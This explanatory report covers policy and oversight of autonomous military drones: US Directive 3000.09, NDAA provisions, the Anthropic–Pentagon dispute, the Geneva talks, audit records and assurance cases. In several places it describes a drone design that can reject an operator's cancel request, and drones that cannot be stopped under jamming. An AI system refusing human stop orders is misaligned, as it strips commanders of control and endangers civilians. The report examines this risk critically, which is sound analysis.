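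Time limits deal with orders that outlast their purpose. A drone could have permission to fire for two hours, after which it must hold fire unless a commander renews the order. The limit works even if the link fails, because the drone needs only a reliable clock. But an enemy could jam the renewals and leave a whole patrol unable to fire. That risk may be acceptable in a standoff, but a force under full attack would probably choose a longer limit.

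Recall is faster when it works, but it depends on a link and on software that carries out the order. Lattice's published design lets a drone reject a request to cancel a task. A submerged drone may have to come near the surface at fixed times to check for messages, which makes it easier to find. An attack order can then remain in force for up to the full interval between checks after a government withdraws it, so political leaders should know that interval before they approve the mission.

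Rival forces also need to know how each other's drones will behave. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports on a wargame about a crisis in the South China Sea, run by Hoover and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Existing rules fit unmanned vessels badly because some require a lookout, which a boat without a crew can't have, and others cover only crewed ships and aircraft. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own drones even if China refused to do the same.

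Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, argues that this would give little away, because the US would probably program its drones to behave that way anyway. It would also leave fewer unpredictable machines in the area. A rival could exploit a published rule by pushing up to its limit. The US could reduce that risk by publishing how its drones avoid collisions while keeping their rules for opening fire secret.

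Hotlines help after something has gone wrong, but only if the other side answers. The US and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. When the US shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Local commanders may need their own line, since they can react sooner than national leaders.

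The caller also needs to know what happened. As in Payne's simulations, a real government may know that its drone fired by accident while its rival sees only the attack. A record of the drone's orders and sensor data could support the caller's explanation, although sharing it might reveal how the weapon works. The explanation will also be more convincing if the caller's other drones have already stopped firing.

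## What do the rules require, and who sets the limit?

In the United States, the power to limit where, when and at what a drone may fire lies mainly with the Pentagon. Its Directive 3000.09 is an internal policy that the deputy defence secretary approved in 2023, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In 2026 members of Congress, an AI supplier and a majority of the governments at a UN conference tried to set limits of their own.

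### What the directive means by human judgement

The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it leaves "appropriate" undefined. It does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service writes that the standard calls for "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" a weapon is used, rather than manual control (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). A person could study the area and decide to launch, and the weapon could then operate alone.

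The commander of the autonomy-forward patrol in the hills might therefore meet the standard before take-off, by setting the mission's limits.

The directive does set some firm requirements for a weapon's design. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Its controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and trained operators must have a clear way to switch functions on and off. The Department of Defense also makes its research and engineering chief responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy. The directive contains no such thresholds, though they may exist elsewhere.

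The policy doesn't apply to unarmed drones, cyber weapons, mines, or munitions that an operator guides by hand. A fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact probably belongs in that last group, so the policy would treat it much like an older wire-guided missile.

### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs unanimous approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer, take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for fielding.

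Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. Project Flytrap in Lithuania wouldn't count as fielding, but sending a few prototypes to a war would.

| Subject | What officials must verify before formal development | What they must verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow for it |
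| Time and area | The weapon will stay within its commander's limits, or else stop or ask | No separate finding |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate finding |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | The safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
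| Operators | No separate finding | Training is adequate, and operators can understand the controls |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's principles | The use of AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The rules require findings on time and area and on risk to non-targets only at the development stage. Officials deciding whether to field the weapon would have to spot a problem with either through the test results or the legal review, perhaps years after the weapon was designed.

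An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside what the officials approved. The directive doesn't define how large a change must be to require new reviews. One new set of target images might pass as routine, but a year of monthly updates could produce a very different weapon even if no single update looked substantial.

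The rules are also harder to apply to a product that can run under either posture. Suppose the drones in the hill patrol always wait for the operator, and the manufacturer adds the 30-second countdown as an optional setting. If the Army intends to use the countdown, the drones need senior review, even if most units leave it off. But a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Drones that could run the countdown, but that the Army plans to use only with an operator's approval, arguably stay exempt. Their commanders would then need specific approval from the senior officials to switch it on. That safeguard is an order to the commander, and the drone itself may not prevent the crew from changing the setting.

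### Exemptions and waivers

Besides semi-autonomous weapons, the directive exempts three kinds of autonomous weapon from senior review:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles on operations
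- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as a jammer

All three exemptions cover only attacks on materiel (equipment, not people). They fit air defence well, but exempt systems still need testing and legal review.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles applies even if the attack isn't fast or numerous, so it might seem to cover the drones at the river that return fire at a machine gun. The gun is materiel but the soldier firing it isn't, and the directive doesn't explain how to classify a target that includes both. If the exemption did apply, a weapon that the three officials had never considered could start a border clash. It is safer to read the exemption as excluding cases where the defenders can expect to hit people.

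The armed services largely sort their own weapons into these groups. They can ask a Pentagon working group whether a system needs senior review, but the directive doesn't require them to. They have to document why a weapon is exempt.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the review. A waiver removes the need for the officials' approval and findings, but the directive's separate rules on testing, legal review and human judgement still apply. Nobody at the top of the department would then have to confirm that the weapon complied with those rules.

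Congress has required the Pentagon to report more about this process. Under the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024, the department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver, including the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, although the Pentagon can add a classified annex. These laws let Congress object only after the Pentagon has acted, so a weapon that received a waiver on the first day of a crisis could be in combat for a month before the committees heard of it.

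### The revision due in September

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the directive. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported that Trump was directing the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

No revised directive appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have revised the directive without publishing it. The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees on any change, so some members of Congress could know about an unpublished revision.

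The memorandum's purpose suggests a shorter or faster review. The House Armed Services Committee wanted a revision that would also extend the policy to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". The policy would then cover the kind of software at issue in the Minab strike.

Just Security argues that the definitions need updating rather than replacing. A revision could state how long an operator's selection of a "specific target group" remains valid once the group has scattered, as might happen when a swarm is sent after a tank formation. Developers would then know whether to build in an expiry time, and the change needn't slow the approval of other systems.

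### What the Senate committee proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to put much of the directive into law. It finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorization bill on 10 June, five days after the presidential memorandum. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee largely accepted the Pentagon's plans for lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee also kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

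The committee then spelled out some of what that would involve:

| Subject | Requirement in the committee's draft |
|---|---|
| Supervision | Human operators can supervise the system and receive enough data to monitor it |
| Interruption | The system has a way for people to intervene or end an engagement |
| Fail-safes | People can take manual control |
| Records | The system keeps the data and logic behind its selection of targets |
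| Review and testing | The existing senior review becomes law, with criteria for tests |
| Incidents | The Pentagon collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a repository |
| Nuclear weapons | Nobody may use autonomy or AI for a decision to launch or detonate one |

The supervision and interruption requirements could change what the Pentagon may buy. Under the current directive, senior officials can approve a weapon that nobody can call off after launch. A drone like the later V2Us, which could not communicate with the outside, would have trouble meeting the committee's terms, and an autonomous submarine that checks for messages twice a day might too. The effect would depend largely on whether the system must allow intervention at every moment or only while its link works. The weaker rule would do little about jamming.

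A drone may reject Lattice's cancel request. This design might satisfy a law that required only a way to intervene, but it would not satisfy one that required the weapon to comply unless stopping would be more dangerous.

Democrats supplied most of the language in the committee's draft, which closely follows a bill that Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June and takes substantial parts from a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping humans in authority over lethal force. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which suggests that the basic idea was not very partisan. The committee didn't adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to bar AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, so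 its draft would still let software help choose a warhead's target, provided that a person decided whether to launch it.

A law would be harder to undo than the directive, even if it didn't change any weapon, because the next defence secretary could withdraw the directive but only Congress can repeal a law.

### The December text

The House and Senate negotiators' text came out on 8 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described it in a press release as the product of its own bill and the version the House passed on 22 July. The text wasn't yet law. Both chambers had released versions that day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that they still differed.

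The opening titles of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) cover procurement and research. They include several sections on autonomy:

- Section 113: standards for networked, autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones
- Section 225: places to test small drones and train with them
- Section 226: "Operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels"
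- Section 241: a plan and report on reconnaissance units built around drones, and on autonomous capabilities

It is unclear from the sources used here whether the negotiators kept the Senate framework. None of the section headings in those two titles mentions human judgement, fail-safes or nuclear launch, but the framework would most naturally come much later in the bill, since the 2026 act put its main AI provisions in Title XV and the rule on notifying Congress of waivers in Title X. The committee's June draft can't settle the question either, because negotiators often remove or rewrite what one chamber proposed.

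Someone looking for the incident repository could mistake Section 217 for it. Section 217 concerns a "test and evaluation repository" at the Pentagon centre that manages test ranges and facilities. A repository of test data isn't necessarily a record of accidents in the field, and the section's title doesn't suggest that suppliers would have to report near misses to it.

The phrase "operational autonomy requirements" in the heading of Section 226 is also ambiguous. It may refer to a minimum, such as how long a boat must run without human help before the Navy buys it, or to a limit on what the boat can do without a person. A minimum would have some value after the boat accidents off California, but it would push the Navy towards more autonomy and leave the use of weapons to other rules.

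The House Armed Services Committee's one-page summary, *FY27 NDAA*, mentions autonomous systems only as something to accelerate. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary instead highlights permission to create a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, though the Arms Control Association describes the same provision as a requirement. Whether the provision permits or requires a command matters for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, because Hegseth might not welcome a command that Congress designed.

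Outside groups kept pressing for limits during the negotiations. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged lawmakers to use this bill to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. The bill is one of the few that Congress passes every year, so a provision left out may have to wait another year.

### May a supplier refuse?

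In February 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, raised the question of whether a company may set limits that the government has not. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to allow any lawful use.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in a statement on 26 February. He accepted that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that current AI models weren't reliable enough to run them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

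Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected that a private company was trying to dictate how the military makes operational decisions. On this view, the law and the chain of command set the limits, and a supplier's terms of use shouldn't add to them.

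The two sides were closer on the use of weapons than they seemed during the argument, but "human involvement" is vague. A commander who launches a drone and lets it choose its targets is involved. US policy may allow this after senior review, but Anthropic's ban would have ruled it out.

On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply-chain risk. The war with Iran began the next day, with Claude still in use alongside Maven. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California soon blocked the measures temporarily, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation, but accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered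 that case. These early rulings concerned how the government may punish a supplier and didn't establish that a supplier has a right to control how the military uses its product.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI says the contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction is weaker than Anthropic's because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve every engagement. It may also change when the Pentagon revises the directive. OpenAI also said it would supply the models only through the cloud, which makes them hard to build into a drone that has to work without a network connection.

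The Pentagon then moved to depend less on any one company. NSPM-11 gave it 120 days to change its procurement processes so that it could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". If one vendor refuses a use, the department can turn to the others.

The Pentagon has a good argument about authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but neither can remove the head of a private company. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work during an operation. A missile maker has no control over a missile after delivering it, but an AI company that hosts its model can change it or cut off access, and a dispute over the meaning of "fully autonomous" could come at a critical moment.

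Anthropic has the better argument about who knows a model's limits, because a developer has usually seen its model fail in more ways than the customer has. Selling the model for a job it can't do reliably would be irresponsible even if the contract permitted it. The Pentagon's own measures for assessing AI models aren't ready. The 2026 defence act gave the department until June 2027 to finish a standard framework, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. The act counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a model that guides a small number of weapons could be left out, although weapons testing would still apply. In his AI strategy memo of 9 January, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

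A supplier should be able to refuse a sale and to specify in advance what it has tested its product for, but the government should be able to decide how to use what it has bought without the supplier reviewing each mission. Both are possible if officials treat any use outside the supplier's stated limits as untested and require further testing and approval for it. This wouldn't satisfy a company that objects to a use on principle, but Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability, which tests can address.

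### Britain and China

Britain's published policy is fairly close to the American one, though worded differently. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", which it says can mean real-time supervision or limits people set on the system beforehand. A British commander could therefore argue, as an American one could, that setting the area, the time and the type of target is enough in some settings. The British text is clearer that a weapon with no such involvement is unacceptable. It doesn't include the American list of exemptions or name three officials who must approve a particular weapon, as the American policy does.

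In 2018, China said it favoured banning the use, but not the development, of a very narrow class of lethal autonomous weapons. Its paper for the UN talks that year listed five characteristics of these weapons: they are lethal, they operate without human control throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of conditions or targets, and they learn and expand their functions beyond what people expect. A weapon apparently needs all five to fall into this class.

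Hardly any weapon in service would fit China's 2018 description. The Harpy isn't indiscriminate, because it attacks only radars that match its library. A drone swarm with a working stop button can be halted. Even a V2U that nobody can contact might not learn in flight. In 2022 China separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones that people keep under control. This leaves room for regulation, but the class China would ban remained close to the 2018 description. China could sign such a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

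These policies are hard to compare by their wording alone. A force could be careful or careless under either "appropriate levels of human judgment" or "context-appropriate human involvement." The American directive at least lets an outsider look up who must approve a weapon and what they are supposed to check.

### The talks in Geneva

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Decisions need consensus, so a single country can block one. The convention's review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*), ended in the early hours of the 21st without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

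Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the member states instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument". The states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the weapons and raised procedural objections. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported negotiating a treaty or were open to it.

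*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the wording over the week. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it done within a year.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
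| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold is a critic of the outcome, but gives a specific sequence of events that partly distinguishes the two countries' roles. Both had weakened the text earlier, but on the last night it was Russia that reportedly refused to accept "negotiate". Russia's chief delegate is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind, so further concessions on the content of a treaty might not have helped.

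Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control". The Swiss are partly right, because the experts now have a text to write and a deadline. But they must write it by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a strong draft in 2028, as they could in 2026.

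Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions left its consensus process and completed treaties in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar ban on autonomous weapons could make the weapons harder to sell and give allies of the United States a reason to demand a human in the loop in joint operations. Unless the three countries joined, it wouldn't bind them, and they would decide through their own policies how much their drones may do alone.

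## What written record shows how the choice was made?

A government that decides for itself how much its drones may do on their own rarely explains the decision in one place. The reasons are usually spread across documents written by different people over several years.

Suppose an army buys the hill patrol with the 30-second countdown, and one of its drones destroys a logging truck. An investigator would want the ten records in this table to find out who chose the countdown and why. Access varies between countries, so the last column gives only the usual practice.

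| Record | Who writes it | What it can show about oversight | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The service buying the system | Whether the buyer wanted approval of each strike or only a way to stop one | Officials and bidders; sometimes the public, in summary |
| Design and hazard analysis | The manufacturer and the service's engineers | Which steps belong to a person, and what happens if that person or the link fails | The project team and safety reviewers |
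| Test plan and report | The service's testers | Whether anyone measured how well operators catch mistakes and stop attacks | Officials and auditors; the public may get a summary |
| Legal weapon review | Government lawyers | Which uses and limits the lawyers had in mind | Officials; governments rarely publish it |
| Senior approval, exemption or waiver | Senior officials, or the service for an exemption | Who accepted the risk, and for which mode | Officials; Congress gets reports on approvals and waivers |
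| Rules of engagement | Commanders and their lawyers | Who may authorise an attack, and when | The forces involved; usually secret |
| Training record | The service | Whether operators practised refusing a bad target | The unit and inspectors |
| Mission settings | The commander and operator | The targets, area, time limit and default for that flight | The unit and investigators |
| Event log | Software, automatically | What the operator saw and did, and when | The unit, investigators and perhaps the manufacturer |
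| Incident report | An investigating officer | Where events departed from the plan | Commanders; sometimes the public, with parts removed |

An investigator learns most by comparing these records. Suppose the army asked for drones that wait for approval, the manufacturer added the countdown as an option, the testers and lawyers examined the drones with it off, and a commander later switched it on. Every document could be accurate, even though nobody had tested or reviewed the drone with the settings it used when it hit the truck. The mission settings would show this, provided the unit saved them before loading the next mission. Switching on the countdown would also break the Department of Defense's rules, even if the drone had hit a real launcher.

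The event log has to cover the operator as well as the drone. For the countdown, it would need to record the time of the alert, what the screen showed, the operator's inputs, any break in the link and the software version. The Pentagon's directive calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit, but it doesn't list what a log must contain. The Senate committee's proposal to keep the data and logic behind target selection was more specific.

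Even a complete log may not show why the software mistook a truck for a launcher. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, accepts that an individual decision by a machine-learning system can be impossible to explain in human terms. If the log includes the original video, however, engineers can run it through the same version of the software and test which changes to the picture alter the classification.

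### An assurance case for the stop button

An assurance case sets out a specific claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why that evidence is enough. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends organising the evidence for US defence AI, from the origins of the training data to cybersecurity tests, around such claims, and updating the case while the system is in service.

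The autonomy-forward patrol depends on the claim that the operator can stop an engagement in time. A tester would need a more precise claim, such as "A trained operator supervising six drones over wooded hills can cancel an attack before its 30-second countdown ends."

The argument is that the attack will stop if the operator notices the alert, spots the mistake and presses the button, and if the drone then receives the order and obeys it, all within 30 seconds. Each step needs its own measurement. The results here are invented:

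| Step | What testers measure | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | Time until the operator looks, including during other work and after hours of quiet | 6 seconds |
| Judge the target | Time to decide, and the share of planted mistakes the operator catches | 12 seconds; 90 percent caught |
| Send the order | Time from pressing the button until the drone receives it, with and without jamming | 2 seconds |
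| Obey the order | Time until the drone cancels, and how often it refuses | 1 second; no refusals |

The steps take 21 seconds on average, which leaves nine seconds to spare. But a few responses may be much slower than average, so testers should also time the whole sequence in each trial and count the late ones. By the rule of three, 300 trials with none late would give 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of stop orders would arrive late in similar conditions. Because the operator in this example also misses one planted mistake in ten, the evidence supports the claim that the operator can stop an attack, but not that the operator will stop every wrong one.

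The claim also holds only if the number of alerts arriving close together is limited. With these timings, an operator who gets three alerts five seconds apart can stop the first two attacks but not the third, because its countdown ends two seconds before the operator finishes judging it.

The whole claim could fail if a tester cut the radio link ten seconds after an alert and the drone still finished its countdown and attacked. With the link cut, a stop order can't reach the drone, however quickly the operator reacts. A drone that relied on a 30-second heartbeat, one of Lattice's defaults, might not detect the break before the countdown ended.

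The developer could make the drone hold fire unless it had received a signal within the last second, and then repeat the tests. Alternatively, the developer could narrow the claim to cover only times when the link works. The narrower claim would be accurate, but the approving officials would have to decide whether to accept a weapon that nobody can stop under jamming.

Assurance cases also have weaknesses. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops with industry and other interested groups, notes that different auditors may reach different verdicts on the same case. Suppliers may also want to hide part of a case to protect trade secrets. If they hid the rule that lets a drone refuse a cancel request, an auditor couldn't judge the claim. Letting the auditor read the rule under a confidentiality agreement would solve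 this without giving it to competitors.

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, so the project should pay someone else to look for evidence that would defeat the case.

### What project teams must write down

The Pentagon's instructions for testing AI are spread across several documents. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the Pentagon's rules for buying software to a hypothetical AI targeting programme. It finds that the team must turn concerns about AI into tests mainly in the test strategy and related plans. It rates the guidance on this as explicit, but only because the Pentagon's AI office has issued a supplement on matters such as AI-specific measures and operating conditions. The core software rules don't fully cover these matters, so a team that followed only those rules could write a plan that looks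 acceptable and never test the software in the haze or woodland where it will fly.

Britain's JSP 936 puts more of the requirements in one place. Project teams must analyse the hazards that AI introduces and report any new ones to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system. They must also analyse how work is split between people and software in every mode, partly to ensure that a human remains accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. If a drone has both a countdown and a wait-for-approval setting, the analysis must cover both. For AI with a major or higher risk, the UK Ministry of Defence also recommends that the team record why it chose AI over existing technology.

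JSP 936 allows a team to argue that AI is no riskier than the human decision-making it replaces. To make that argument, the team needs a measured human error rate, which armies rarely have.

The risk rating determines who must approve a project. Projects with the two highest ratings go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Those rated as major risks go to a defence-wide committee, and lower-rated ones stay with the organisation running them. The rating is based on the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended, so a team that counts the stop button as a safeguard could get a lower rating and a less senior approver. Whoever checks the rating should ask for the assurance case first, because the rating may be lower on the strength of a button that hasn't been tested.

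The ministry describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point", since many of the supporting tools were still in development when it was published. Teams that can't yet comply must understand the risk and plan how they will do so. This is realistic, but it means nobody can assume a British system meets the standard just because the standard exists.

### What Congress and the public can read

The US reports to Congress on approvals and waivers could show members of the defence committees whether the military currently authorises any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Just Security reads the directive as meaning that it doesn't, and knows of no report to the contrary, but the Pentagon hasn't directly confirmed this and outsiders can't verify it. The reporting duty extends only to those committees, so even an unclassified notice doesn't reach the public unless somebody releases it.

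A weapon that the Army classes as semi-autonomous needs neither senior approval nor a waiver, so it might not appear in these reports. The key record would be the note explaining why the weapon is exempt. Under the directive, the Army should write this note before formal development and again before fielding. For drones with an optional countdown, the note could be the most revealing document in the file, because it should explain how the Army intends to use the drones. The directive doesn't require the Army to send the note to Congress.

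Outsiders can read some test results in the yearly review from the Pentagon's test director (DOT&E). The *2025 Annual Report* describes a need for testing to keep up with autonomy and AI. These reports help most with the large programmes that the office oversees, and a small drone that an army buys quickly may never appear in one.

Britain publishes a good deal about its process for responsible military AI but little about particular weapons. Seventeen defence organisations, from the Army to the nuclear weapons maker AWE, have each named a senior officer for responsible AI. Each organisation must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises these statements. All the organisations reported a need for more qualified staff, which the ministry calls the most significant challenge. The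 summary is useful evidence of how well the ministry is organised, but it doesn't assess individual weapons, and the senior officers don't certify systems. Readers therefore can't use it to find out whether a particular drone waits for approval.

Other parts of the British record are harder to get. The public version of JSP 936 replaces references to some internal policies with a placeholder, although the ministry says this makes no material difference to the content. *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a set of cards for discussing AI ethics, says the second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, isn't available to the public. But the ministry publishes minutes of its ethics panel, which includes critics. The agenda in *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) lists briefings by the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency on how they were putting the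 policy into practice.

### A command system without logs

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new system for connecting soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology officer responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing".

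Stone (2025) reported in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* that any authorised user of the prototype could open all its applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and that no log tracked what they did. The prototype also ran outside companies' applications that the Army hadn't checked for security. One had 25 serious code vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. According to Collins (2025) in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, Chiulli also complained of a rush to add capabilities "without actual oversight".

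The memo was about security, but the same gaps would undermine human supervision of a strike. A rule that an authorised officer must approve each attack is hard to enforce if an investigator can't establish who used the system. A recorded approval is also weak evidence that the named officer gave it if the system doesn't limit who can enter one.

Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot", and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone in early October that the Army had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. He said he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. The final 2026 defence bill would still withhold half of the Army's NGC2 money until lawmakers got more detail on testing, fielding and other matters, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers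 Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*.

By August 2026 the Army could give a much better account of NGC2's security. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that NGC2 now combined more than 40 applications around Anduril's Lattice. Each application underwent code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before joining the system, and security teams continued to scan it afterwards. When one application behaved oddly in a recent test, monitoring tools automatically isolated it while staff investigated. The Army had also made vendors replace a log-in that required soldiers to type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. The log-in change matters for the record too, because soldiers who find logging in that difficult are tempted to share a session.

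These are mostly the Army's own descriptions, and they cover software checks in more detail than records of what users do. They don't establish whether an investigator could now reconstruct who approved a particular strike. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an independent account by Congress's auditors, adds that the Army's test command writes a detailed report after several of the test events, including users' observations and recommendations. The command's report on a test in early 2026 described progress throughout the system but left a review of vulnerabilities to later events. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Army chose Anduril to lead the system's shared data layer in June, before that summer's large field test.

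The Army deserves some credit for this record, because an official described the problem plainly in a memo, and the Army and its suppliers then worked on it. But the public learned of the memo only because journalists obtained it.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Without records, it is hard to tell whether Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones acted alone in Libya. The reported lack of a data link doesn't settle the dispute, because it is consistent with two different events. An operator might have marked a truck on the screen before the link failed and the drone completed the dive. That would resemble the target lock on Ukraine's Shrike, and under US policy the drone would be acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. Or the operator might have sent the drone to an area with instructions to attack any truck it recognised, which would make it an autonomous weapon. The wreckage and any video taken from the ground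 could look the same in both cases.

A few records would show whether a person or the drone chose the targets. The mission settings would give the drone's mode and its permitted targets. The control station's log would show whether anyone marked a truck before the attack, and the link log would show when contact ended. The software version would help establish what the drone could do at the time, which may differ from what the maker's brochure describes today. No such records for these attacks appear to be public. Without them, it is reasonable to conclude only that the drone may have chosen its own targets.

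The drone's log should not be stored only on board, because it is destroyed when the drone explodes. The drone could send its log to the control station until the link fails, but the last seconds would be missing, and they might be the ones in dispute. The settings saved before launch would still considerably narrow the possible explanations for the choice.

Whoever holds the records may have a reason to change them. The force that launched the drone might want to avoid blame, and the manufacturer might want to protect its sales. A force could reduce this problem by sending a digital fingerprint of the settings to an outside inspector before each mission. The inspector couldn't read the settings from the fingerprint, but could use it to detect any later change to them.

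### How much can a government publish?

Some secrecy protects soldiers. If an enemy learned which features the software uses to recognise a launcher, it could build better decoys. If it learned the exact rules of engagement, it would know how close it could come without drawing fire.

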